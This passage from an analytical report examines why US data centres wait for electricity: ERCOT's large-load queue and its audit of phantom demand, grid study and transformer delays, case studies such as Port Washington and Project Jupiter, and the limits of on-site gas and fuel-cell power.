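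Meanwhile, ERCOT had begun to sort the queue. In a second *ERCOT Update*, Vegas (2026) told a Texas House committee that about 205 GW was eligible for Batch Zero on 28 July. Another 274 GW, from 315 projects, had no qualifying study. A further 20 GW had studies, but its developers had not submitted a model of how their equipment would behave during grid disturbances.

By mid-September, ERCOT had placed 362 loads totalling 191.8 GW in Batch Zero and left out 373 projects totalling more than 300 GW (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The excluded total is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of phantom demand, but exclusion only means that a project was not ready for this study. ERCOT plans a new batch about every six months.

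A place in Batch Zero does not make a project likely to be built. The United States would need 12 to 14 years to build the 191.8 GW in this one Texas study, even if it added capacity every year at the 14–16 GW that SynMax expected nationwide for 2026.

ERCOT said on 5 November that developers had responded to the audit for 93% of 465 projects, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. As of June, only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey about their use of resources, McEntush reports.

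The audit's results were still unpublished in late November, so it is not yet known how many requests it will remove. ERCOT was due to report on 10 December, and the commission was due to discuss the findings a week later. In September, Abbott told state environmental regulators to hold back permits for data centres until the review was complete, but they resumed normal work on 16 November, before it was finished. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised to stop approvals again until legislators pass stricter laws.

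### Three announcements and a test for the rest

APR Energy's campus fits the same pattern as Data City and Cloudburst, the projects that SemiAnalysis cited in its case against Sightline's list:

| Project | Announced capacity | First phase | Promised for | Progress by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data City | 5,000 MW | 300 MW | 2026 | No work visible from satellites |
| APR Energy | 400 MW | Size not given | Early 2026 | No news since the announcement |
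| Cloudburst | 1,200 MW | 50 MW | Third quarter of 2026, later the fourth | Ground broken, shell not started |

The first phase makes up only 6% of Data City's announced capacity and 4% of Cloudburst's.

SemiAnalysis's test for a credible project, at least two of land, power and permits and preferably all three, accepts several kinds of evidence for each:

- **Land:** the developer has bought the site, or has a purchase agreement, a long-term lease or an exclusivity agreement.
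- **Power:** the developer has a grid connection or has procured its own generation.
- **Permits:** the developer has construction approvals and, if it plans to generate power on site, air permits.

SemiAnalysis also looks for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because suppliers want deposits. The Cloudburst project lacked many approvals when it was announced in February 2025, but it broke ground that November and won the county's approval in April 2026. SemiAnalysis now considers it a real project but expects it to be late. The test separates serious projects from speculative ones better than it predicts when they will open.

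The list has gaps even for that purpose. An exclusivity agreement counts as land but may cost far less than buying the site. The list also omits having a tenant, although SemiAnalysis itself doubted the project partly because APR Energy had none.

### What phantom demand costs

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that moratoriums, local protests and unfounded announcements produce "fear in headlines and roughly nothing in delivered 2026 megawatts". That is plausible for 2026, since the projects involved were never going to open that year. But requests to connect projects that won't be built do most harm earlier, while grid planners are deciding whom to connect and what to build.

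ERCOT designed its old study process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects but then received 225 new requests, ABC13 reports. It studied each project separately and did not reserve capacity for those it had already studied. Whenever another project affected the same part of the grid, the earlier results became invalid and ERCOT had to redo the study for every affected project that was not yet energised. Vegas told the senators that this cycle could add years to a project. A speculative request could therefore delay a funded campus nearby even if the speculator never built anything. Batch studies are meant to end the cycle by reserving the capacity they allocate.

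Phantom requests also distort forecasts. ERCOT's 2032 forecast fell from 368 GW to about 175 GW, a drop of more than twice the grid's record demand. Planners who believed the higher figure would build far too much, and other customers could be left paying for lines to campuses that are never built. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned data centre capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Utilities that invest to meet that expected demand share the risk.

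Texas has reduced this danger. Senate Bill 6 makes applicants pay for most of their own upgrades, and after 2026 ERCOT's forecast will include only large loads with a signed connection agreement that meets the new standards. The stricter rule could leave ERCOT too little time to plan lines for genuine customers who sign late.

McEntush argues that the August pause was as much a response to how developers apply for power as to the data centres themselves, because planners could not tell which requests were real. Election-year politics and local anger about water, noise and bills also played a part. The pause delayed funded projects still awaiting approval as well as speculative ones.

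## Why do funded projects wait for electricity?

A campus with land, money and a tenant can still open late, because several sets of tasks run in parallel and the slowest determines the opening date. The developer constructs and fits out the buildings. Manufacturers make the transformers and switchgear. The utility, the grid operator and the state regulator handle the grid connection, most of which is on land the developer doesn't own. Full commissioning needs live power, so it comes last whichever set of tasks is slowest.

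Suppose the buildings take 20 months, the transformers 30 and the grid connection 48. Halving the construction time would not bring the opening forward. A six-month stoppage in construction would not delay it either, because the buildings would still be ready 22 months before the power. A delay in one part can also delay another. Ansar and colleagues give the example of a transformer shortage that delays the grid connection, so developers turn to emergency generators, which need their own permits.

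### From request to live connection

The developer first tells the local utility how much power it wants, where, and by what date. Engineers at the utility or grid operator then do a *load study*, in which they add the new load to a model of the network to check whether any lines or transformers would overload.

The grid study alone can take longer than building a data center on a fast schedule. PJM, the grid operator for an area that includes northern Virginia, now runs three full system studies in each cycle. On 16 November 2026 it asked federal regulators to approve a single 12-month process for loads of 50 MW or more, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM claims the new process should be twice as fast, which implies that the current one takes about two years. It expects to open the first application window in late November 2027,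 so the first results would come in late 2028 at the earliest.

The next step is an *agreement* on who pays. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns most of the high-voltage lines in eastern Wisconsin, requires a special agreement for connections that serve more than 100 MW or cost more than $100 million to build. Urban Milwaukee's *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs* (2026) describes the terms ATC proposed for a Microsoft campus. ATC would start charging the local utility when the new lines enter service, whether or not Microsoft is using them, and continue for 15 years after the last line is finished. The utility can pass the charge on, so a data centre that finishes after its power line would pay for the line before using it.

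On 13 August 2026, the utility Georgia Power postponed the start of its 25-year contract to supply OpenAI's planned $20 billion data centre near the Georgia coast, because state regulators had signalled that they would object (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). An outright objection would have caused a 30-day delay. By postponing voluntarily, Georgia Power gained 12 days to address the regulators' concerns, with a new deadline of 26 August. Only the contract date had moved, although the headline suggests a delay to the campus itself. A long dispute would be more serious, since a utility has little reason to order equipment for a customer without a contract.

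If the study calls for a new high-voltage line, a state regulator usually has to give *transmission approval*. WKAR's *Mid-Michigan powerline project narrows route options, begins state application process* (2026) sets out the timetable for a 55-mile, 345-kilovolt line that ITC Michigan wants to build across three counties. ITC filed its plan in November 2026. It must hold public meetings, scheduled for January 2027, and then wait at least six months before it can apply. The state commission then has a year to decide. ITC expects to start building in 2030 and finish in 2032. Even if the commission approved the line in the summer of 2028, construction would not start for well over a year, presumably because ITC would need time for land, detailed design and equipment. The line is meant to strengthen the regional grid, so ITC may feel less urgency than a company with a data centre waiting.

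The transmission company has to keep the existing grid running during the *line and substation works*. ATC added temporary bypass lines to one of its Wisconsin plans for this reason.

The last stage is *energisation*, which for a large campus normally happens in blocks as parts of the new network are finished. Grid operators can also offer an early block on weaker terms. PJM's proposal includes an interim service and a "non-firm" service, which lets the operator withhold power when the grid is short of supply.

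### Connection times and building times

Published connection times are mostly longer than building times, but they don't start from the same point.

| What was timed | Time | Starting point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI campuses, to operation | Just over 1 to about 3.6 years | Land clearing or permits | Epoch AI |
| A typical data centre, to completion | 18–24 months | Start of construction | Ansar and colleagues |
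| A data centre, to delivery | Can exceed 4 years | Land purchase | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Grid connection, northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Connection request | Ansar and colleagues |
| Grid connection, several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years | Not specified | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| One 345 kV line, Michigan | 5–6 years | Filing of the plan | WKAR |

The range for AI campuses comes from a summary of Epoch AI's data by GlobeSt, a property news site. The summary doesn't specify whether "operation" means the first working building or a full gigawatt, and part of the range is projection because some of the campuses were unfinished. At Abilene, the first building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. If a developer in PJM's area started clearing land on the day it applied for power and built at that speed, it would finish the building before the study was complete.

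Developers usually apply for power much earlier. Epoch AI starts counting when work on the land becomes visible or a local permit appears, and by then many developers have been negotiating for power for some time. The wait between finished buildings and live power should therefore be shorter than the difference between the rows suggests. The longest waits are also on the most crowded grids, and developers have started to go elsewhere. According to Ansar and colleagues, Atlanta overtook northern Virginia for growth in occupied capacity in 2024, partly because power was easier to get.

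Ansar and colleagues also write that American grid connections took more than four years on average, from request to operation, between 2018 and 2023. Their source is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's work on a queue dominated by solar, wind and storage projects. The figure measures how long power plants wait to connect, so it is a poor guide to the wait for electricity customers.

### Transformers, crews and testing

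The utility's substation and the customer's both need large transformers and switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate a fault. Ansar and colleagues put the lead time for power transformers at two to three years, up from weeks, and describe switchgear as similarly constrained.

A single part can delay a whole transformer order. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote three to five years for bushings for Reinhausen tap changers. A tap changer adjusts a transformer's voltage, and a bushing is the insulated sleeve that carries a conductor through a casing. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main electrical equipment three to four years ahead. New factories will take time to help. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

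The quoted wait for a transformer can be four years, twice the time needed to build a campus, but it applies to new orders. Several campuses announced in 2024 are already running because the big cloud companies reserve their equipment early. Suppliers also hold places for buyers who pay in advance, so shortages fall hardest on developers with less cash. Some American buyers have turned to Chinese manufacturers, though SemiAnalysis says few will admit it. SemiAnalysis also says lead times have stabilised over the past year, but most critical items still take more than a year.

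Skilled labour is harder to reserve. Electricians and cooling engineers take years to train, and several huge campuses may compete for the same crews. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, companies at Abilene pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Some of these companies plan to use more prefabricated sections on their next campuses, which moves part of the work into factories. Neither report gives the number of months the labour shortage adds.

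After the roof goes on, crews install power and cooling equipment, racks and network cables. Epoch AI assumes by default that this takes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. If it sees no cooling or power equipment by then, it postpones the estimated opening date until the equipment appears. This makes the estimate more realistic, but readers can't tell from a later date alone whether the owner was waiting for a chiller or for the utility.

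### Port Washington, Wisconsin

The clearest American example of a grid delay is Project Lighthouse, the codename for a campus that Vantage is developing with Oracle and OpenAI in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee. Its four buildings will have 902 MW of IT power and need about 1.3 GW in total, according to TechRadar's *‘A meaningful risk’*. The local utility, We Energies, currently supplies less than 100 MW to its largest customer.

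We Energies asked ATC for the connection because its own network could not support the campus. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project* describes the resulting design, which included roughly 90 to 107 miles of new and updated high-voltage lines and four or five new substations. Planners had already wanted part of this for other reasons, and in 2024 the regional grid operator, MISO, approved lines and substations in eastern Wisconsin on a much slower timetable. MISO first awarded some of the substations to a cheaper bidder, Viridon. In March 2026 it reassigned them to ATC, which argued that it was better placed to have them ready by early 2028, five years ahead of the original deadline (Urban Milwaukee, *Who Will Build Wisconsin’s Grid for New Data Centers?*, 2026).

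ATC applied to the state commission in September 2025, hoping to start building in May 2026 and to serve the campus by December 2027, Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports. The commission accepted the application as complete on 15 December 2025, which started a 180-day legal deadline that could be extended by another 180 days. ATC then redesigned routes, added the bypass lines and revised its costs, and by July it had filed or refiled 564 documents, according to Schulz (2026), in *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan*. By then ATC hoped to start building in December 2026 and finish within about a year.

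On 1 July an administrative law judge ordered ATC to list every change, and on 15 July he found that it had not complied. Late changes needed further environmental review, and the deadline left no time for it. If the commission had missed the deadline, the project could have gone ahead by default. Even so, Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center* (2026) reports that We Energies told investors at the end of July that the campus was on schedule. On 6 August the commission voted unanimously to withdraw its finding that the application was complete. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026) says this was not a denial, but ATC had to start again. The final order followed on 10 September.

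ATC called its revisions routine and pointed to a solar farm that the commission had approved after the developer moved an entire substation late in the review. The commission's chair, Summer Strand, blamed "unrealistic and unreasonable speed-to-power expectations". Her explanation fits the events better, since ATC filed a design it was still working out to meet the data centre's date, and then lost nearly a year of review because the design changed.

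Kiefer (2026), in *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*, reported the new application on 15 September, so TechRadar's filing date of 18 September is too late. The cost has risen from $1.4–1.7 billion to $2.48–2.72 billion, according to Schulz (2026), in *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever*. About $1.1 billion of that is for a system to steady the grid when the campus's demand swings. According to the application, Oracle will fund this system. Without it, the project costs about the same as before. The preferred route now mostly follows existing lines, which should remove some objections, although TMJ4's *'We won't stop fighting'* found landowners along the alternate route still determined to oppose it.

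The data firm Aterio estimates that Vantage's campus will get partial service around June 2028 and the full 1.3 GW around April 2029, TechRadar reports. Vantage had asked for roughly 310 MW in 2027 and projected a peak of 438 MW that year. The peak is 1.41 times the request, so the smaller figure may be IT power alone. Vantage expected to need the full 1.3 GW from 2028. If that meant the start of the year, full power would arrive about 15 months late.

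The legal deadlines allow a rough check on Aterio's dates. State rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature give the commission 30 days to decide whether an application is complete, and treat it as complete if the commission doesn't respond. If the new application passed that check by mid-October 2026, the commission must rule by mid-April 2027, or by mid-October with the extension. ATC's earlier plan left about a year for construction. At that pace, the lines would be ready between spring and autumn 2028, and June 2028 fits a ruling in May or June 2027. But a year is a tight schedule for this much work. Tom Content, who heads a consumer group that represents ratepayers, had already asked whether meeting the 2027 date would mean double or triple overtime. The completeness check could also cause delay, because the last one took about three months.

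No ruling on the lines themselves is due before spring. The main legal development since September was the October settlement of a lawsuit over the campus's environmental permits. According to WUWM's *Wisconsin DNR ordered to review environmental impacts of data centers* (2026), the settlement requires a statewide study of large data centres by January 2028 but does not stop work at Port Washington. Vantage will pay for the study.

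Satellite images from September 2026 show two of the four buildings enclosed. Epoch AI allows 150 days from enclosure to first operation, so the two buildings could be ready in about February 2027, some 16 months before Aterio expects any power from the new lines. Vantage may slow the interior work to match the power date, or look for another source of electricity.

### Delays inside the fence

At DataOne's site for Nebius in New Jersey, the delay arose on the customer's side of the meter. DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, planned to finish its first 50 MW building in four months by using precast parts and prefabricated equipment. An executive on the project acknowledged in a public post that late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the shell then went up very quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work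 inside took far longer.

In September 2025 the executive still described the building as about to be delivered. That month's satellite images showed only the first set of chillers, enough for 25 MW, going onto the roof. On 15 December crews were still installing the second set. SemiAnalysis relied on the chillers to estimate that about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW was energised, so its estimate measures cooling. The satellite images would have looked the same if the utility had been ready to supply all 100 MW. Nothing in SemiAnalysis's account suggests that grid power was short.

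Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that now also hosts AI servers, ran into several problems at its campus in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to start handing over space to the cloud company CoreWeave, at Denton and other sites, by the middle of 2025. Early in 2025 it disclosed permitting difficulties, which it said it had resolved, and set a target of 250 MW by the end of the year. NVIDIA's changes to its GB200 servers also forced Core Scientific to redesign parts of the site. By the summer the company was attributing delays to weather and construction. Images from 29 October showed several buildings with no chillers, and SemiAnalysis concluded that the company would miss its year-end target.

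SemiAnalysis also suspects that an exploded transformer contributed to the delay. If so, it would be fair to say the site was waiting for power equipment. That is a different problem from a grid with no spare capacity, because a replacement transformer would solve it.

### Separating power delays from construction delays

The power supply caused a late opening if the buildings could have used the electricity had it arrived on the promised date. In New Jersey, most of the extra power would have gone unused in December 2025.

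Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, with a combined capacity of nearly 100 MW, stood empty and might stay that way for years. Ansar and colleagues, who cite the report, attribute such waits to late substation transformers and grid upgrades. Faster construction would not have helped, because the buildings were already complete.

| Project | What was missing | Main cause | Length of delay |
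|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington | Approved power lines | Power supply | About 15 months for full power, by Aterio's estimate |
| Santa Clara | Substation equipment and grid upgrades | Power supply | Possibly years |
| Nebius, New Jersey | Chillers and interior work | Construction | Four or five months for the first 50 MW |
| Core Scientific, Denton | Chillers, after permit and design problems | Mostly construction | Past the end-of-2025 target |
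| OpenAI, Georgia | Regulators' consent to a supply contract | Contract approval | 12 days initially |

The delay at Port Washington is still a forecast, and the project will count as waiting for electricity only if Vantage finishes the buildings before the power arrives. The power delays in this small group are longer than the measured construction delay in New Jersey, but the group isn't a random sample. Reporters are more likely to write about a finished building that goes without power for years than one that opens four months late.

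Surveys often combine the two causes. A CBRE report that Ansar and colleagues cite found that power constraints were extending data centre *construction* timelines by 24 to 72 months. Projects probably spent many of those months waiting for a connection while no building took place. SemiAnalysis also has no separate category for the grid, dividing delays into unrealistic announcements, optimistic construction schedules, and permits or local opposition. It would probably count a project like Port Washington as a permitting delay, though the permit was for a power line.

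## Can power plants built on site close the gap?

A developer that can't wait years for a grid connection can build a power plant next to its data centre, but few of the planned plants are running. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs the market-intelligence firm Cleanview, which tracks power projects, found 59 American data centres with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation. About 2 GW of it was operating in mid-2026.

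Developers do this for speed. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) calculates that, at that rate, opening 200 MW six months early brings in $1–1.2 billion. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a power plant for a data centre with 1 GW of IT power at about $5 billion. That is roughly six months of the data centre's revenue. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis.

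Elon Musk's xAI brought mobile gas generators to its Memphis site in 2024 and switched on its first GPUs about four months after site work began. Many developers have since copied this approach, usually with *bridge power*, in which a campus runs on its own plant until the utility can supply it, then keeps the plant as backup. Others plan to stay off the grid permanently.

### How the equipment compares

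An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. A reciprocating engine burns gas in cylinders, as a car engine does. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Nearly all the fuel cells on order for data centres come from one company, Bloom Energy. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine.

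Pandey and colleagues provide most of the figures below. The figure for the wait for combined-cycle turbines comes from *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also published by SemiAnalysis. The 90-day figure for fuel cells is Bloom's own claim, reported in Hindustan Times' *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems*.

| Equipment | One unit | Wait for delivery | Installation | Cost per kW | Efficiency |
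|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 | About 33–40% |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | Weeks to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | As little as 90 days, including installation | Weeks | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% |
| Combined-cycle plant | Up to 1 GW or more | 3–4 years | 2 years or more | Not given | Over 60% |

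The efficiency range for aeroderivatives is inferred from Pandey and colleagues' statement that combined-cycle plants are 50–80% more efficient than a turbine alone. The efficiency figure for engines is inferred from a gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues cite, in which 150 million cubic feet a day would run about 750 MW.

Combined-cycle plants use the least fuel but would be ready too late for most developers. Only one of the projects Thomas reviewed is due to use heavy-duty turbines, the type used in large combined-cycle plants. Turbine orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Utilities compete for the same turbines but buy fewer engines, so data centre developers have increasingly turned to engines. But engines need a lot of upkeep. Pandey and colleagues estimate that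 a 2 GW plant with 500 small engines would need more than 2,000 minor services a year, or about 40 a week.

Bloom can't deliver its largest orders in 90 days. It makes about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and plans to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026. Oracle wants up to 2.45 GW for one campus in New Mexico, and in November SpaceX applied for a permit for 4.3 GW in Texas. Those two projects alone would take more than three years of output at 2 GW a year.

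Most large on-site plants need batteries because training a model makes a data centre's demand rise and fall faster than a turbine can follow. At xAI's first Memphis site, the load swung by 10–20 MW several times a second, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries after the turbines struggled to match it. Batteries can also cover a short outage. Meta's plant at Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 350 MW of gas generation and 339 MW of batteries that can run at full power for two hours.

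Fuel cells also respond slowly, so Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the New Mexico campus would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, but the largest precedent is 58 MW. An off-grid site also has to trip its own breakers during a short circuit. Turbines and engines then supply five to ten times their normal current, which a breaker can easily detect. Batteries and fuel cells supply at most about twice their normal current, so they need extra equipment.

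### Air permits

American regulators classify a gas plant by the pollution it would emit if it ran at full capacity all year. For most plants, emissions above 250 tons a year of any one pollutant trigger a major review, with air-quality modelling and public comment, which can add years. The threshold is 100 tons for combined-cycle plants and lower still where the air is already poor.

A data centre's power plant doesn't have to be very large to reach the limit of 250 tons a year. Holbrook and colleagues consider a plant with good pollution controls, which emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. It would emit 241 tons a year at 250 MW and reach the limit at about 259 MW. A 1 GW plant of the same kind would emit almost four times the limit.

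Developers therefore consider permitting rules when choosing a state. Texas approved Crusoe's permit for a 360 MW plant at Abilene in six days, Cleanview reports. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis campus just across the border in Mississippi, where an exemption let it run "temporary" turbines for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court.

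Regulators in New Jersey were much less accommodating. They repeatedly blocked the air permit for 400 MW of gas engines that Nebius planned at the campus where construction was already behind schedule. Nebius then turned to fuel cells, which emit far less. It has promised Microsoft computing capacity in nine stages, and seven of them depend on the on-site plant, so finishing the buildings faster would not have been enough to meet the contract.

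### Why nameplate capacity exceeds the load

Pandey and colleagues estimate that the American grid supplies power 99.93% of the time, so an average customer loses it for about six hours a year. A campus without a grid supply has to match that with a single plant, so it needs spare generators. Under a common standard, N+1+1, the plant has enough units to carry the full load (N), one more to cover a sudden failure, and another to allow for maintenance. On a large site, each spare may be a group of machines.

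Pandey and colleagues apply this to a data centre with 200 MW of facility power. It would need nine 30 MW turbines, with seven running at about 95% of their capacity, one ready to start and one in reserve. Their nameplate capacity, the total of the makers' ratings, is 270 MW. Alternatively, it would need 26 engines of 11 MW each, with 23 running at about 80% and three spare, for a total of 286 MW. Turbines lose output in hot weather, so a site in the American Southwest may need ten or eleven, or up to 330 MW.

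At the same ratio of 270 to 200, the notional 1,000 MW campus would need 45 turbines of 30 MW each, or 1,350 MW in total. One database could list the campus at 714 MW (IT power), another at 1,000 MW (facility power) and a third at 1,350 MW (generation), and all three would be correct. The difference grows with larger turbines. If each turbine produced 400 MW, the campus would need three running and two spare, or 2,000 MW in total.

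Real plants with many small units can manage with fewer spares. At Shackelford County, Texas, the energy company VoltaGrid is supplying 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling and other site uses, and only 10–17% to redundancy. (Thomas gives the engines as 2.58 GW, which would leave more to spare.)

Some companies save money by accepting more interruptions. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta designs many of its own AI data centres for 99% availability, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Training can tolerate these interruptions because a run can resume from a saved checkpoint.

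### Plans and working plants

Thomas used permits, company filings and satellite images to sort the 59 projects by stage:

| Stage in mid-2026 | Projects | Generation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 37% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% |

Three-quarters of the operating capacity belongs to xAI, and most of the rest is at Abilene. Developers announced 92% of the total after the start of 2025, so the operating share is low mostly because the plans are new.

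Thomas expects 2.8–3.2 GW of on-site plants to be operating by the end of 2026. That would include about 1 GW added in the second half of the year. SynMax forecast 8–10 GW of new US data centre capacity for the same six months. For the end of 2027, Thomas gives a range of 5–13 GW. The top of that range assumes that every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule. It also relies on 7.8 GW that he describes as "under construction", although his table lists only 1.1 GW with that status. The 7.8 GW includes projects where builders have started the data centre but not the power plant.

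Holbrook and colleagues also forecast about 3 GW for the end of 2026, but their figure is for IT power. Supplying that could take 4–5 GW of generators, so the two forecasts are further apart than they look.

Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks power plants, has a much larger count. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) lists 189 GW of American gas plants intended to power data centres directly. The total was 97 GW at the end of 2025, according to Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*. EUCI, an energy training company, reports that 16.9 GW of gas plants for data centres are under construction. That is 9% of the 189 GW but fifteen times Cleanview's figure. The lists probably include different plants and define construction differently.

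Thomas told Axios for *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* that about 30% of proposed gas plants have historically reached operation, and that he expects 20–25% of current American proposals to do so. That would be 38–47 GW of the 189 GW. The share may be lower for plants meant for data centres, because uncertainty about data centre projects is his reason for expecting a lower rate than in the past.

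Equipment orders are better evidence than announcements. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centres, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. But they also describe speculators who order turbines without a site and then sell their places in the manufacturers' queues. One place sold for 16% above the original price.

Permits are weaker evidence. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under four weeks for a $900 fee, but the approval doesn't show that the developer has a tenant, financing or gas. The Nexus Hubbard campus, also in Texas, has a pending permit application for 5,230 MW of generation but a known gas contract for only about 750 MW. Plans for on-site power can therefore include phantom capacity, just as the large-load queue does.

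### Abilene

Crusoe's plant at Abilene adds to a grid supply that is too small. Its ten turbines total 360 MW, and Crusoe finished them in January 2026. Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, reports that Crusoe's chief data centre officer, Chris Dolan, said in September that grid and gas power together serve the first 1.2 GW of the campus while the company waits for more grid capacity.

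Epoch AI estimates that each building needs 147 MW of facility power at full load, so the older 200 MW substation could supply one building but not two. The turbines raise the supply to 560 MW, close to the 588 MW that four buildings would need. By September Oracle had delivered six buildings, which would need about 880 MW, so either some of the new 1 GW substation was live by then or the buildings were running well below capacity.

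Crusoe saved money by leaving out diesel backup generators, and it can use the turbines as backup once the grid supply is large enough. The site has been less reliable than a normal data centre. The Information, cited by Cleanview, reported that it went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Cleanview doesn't say whether the gas plant was at fault.

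### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was designed without a backup grid supply. Oracle is developing the campus for OpenAI, with 1.3 GW of IT power. It needs an on-site power plant and a new pipeline to bring the gas.

In November 2025 the developers applied for permits for two separate turbine plants. The plants could have emitted up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers offered to restrict their operation to keep each just under the 250-ton limit. The state's environment department objected that it couldn't enforce caps so close to the limit. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department accepted the applications for review. The state then received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. On 27 April 2026 the developers withdrew the applications and switched to Bloom fuel cells, which would emit about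 37 tons.

Fuel cells still need gas, and the planned Green Chile pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day. That is enough to generate about 2.45 GW at 50% efficiency, so the fuel cells would need most or all of it at full output. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to have it in service by 15 August 2026 and applied for fast-track approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how the fast-track application failed. In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. In April, FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the project. Transwestern didn't resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, and FERC opened a full review on 15 May. The state land commissioner refused the route again in July (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project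 Jupiter pipeline again*).

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029, although Oracle had told investors that month that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis has since become much less pessimistic. Transwestern gave FERC a new in-service date of 1 February 2027, and in September Holbrook and colleagues estimated first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. On this estimate, first gas would arrive within Oracle's original window, but most of the power would come a year or more after it.

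Even the later estimate now looks optimistic, because the air permit faces new problems. In October, new modelling requested by state staff roughly doubled the expected pollutant concentrations, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). The data centre buildings were nearly complete, but work on the power plant had not begun. Days later, the developers proposed a design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35%, according to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* reports that in November the power developer gave up its right to a permit decision by the 23rd rather than risk a refusal. The public hearing is due to start on 7 December.

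The pipeline's prospects are better. FERC's staff found that it would have no significant environmental effects, and 12 states have urged approval, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. New Mexico's attorney general argues that the review should also have covered the data centre's emissions, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (2026).

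Oracle has asked for a grid connection after all. The local utility, El Paso Electric, would supply power for late construction work, initial commissioning and emergency backup. County commissioners are due to vote on the connection on 8 December, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). It might let Oracle test finished buildings before the gas arrives, but Oracle has not proposed it as the campus's main supply.

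### Slower and dearer, or the main way round the queue?

Cleanview argues that on-site power has made OpenAI's Stargate sites slower and more expensive than their rivals. Amazon started its New Carlisle campus at about the same time as Stargate's Abilene site and used grid power. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, while a typical building without chips costs $9–11 billion.

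The power plant explains only part of either difference. Buildings three and four at Abilene were due in March 2026, and Epoch AI dates their start to late May. Crusoe had finished the turbines in January, so a power shortage was probably not the main reason for that delay. The cost difference is $8–10 billion per gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis puts a complete on-site plant at about $5 billion. Building quickly may account for much of the rest.

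New Carlisle is also a poor guide to what a developer could get from the grid today. Pandey and colleagues note that the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush of requests.

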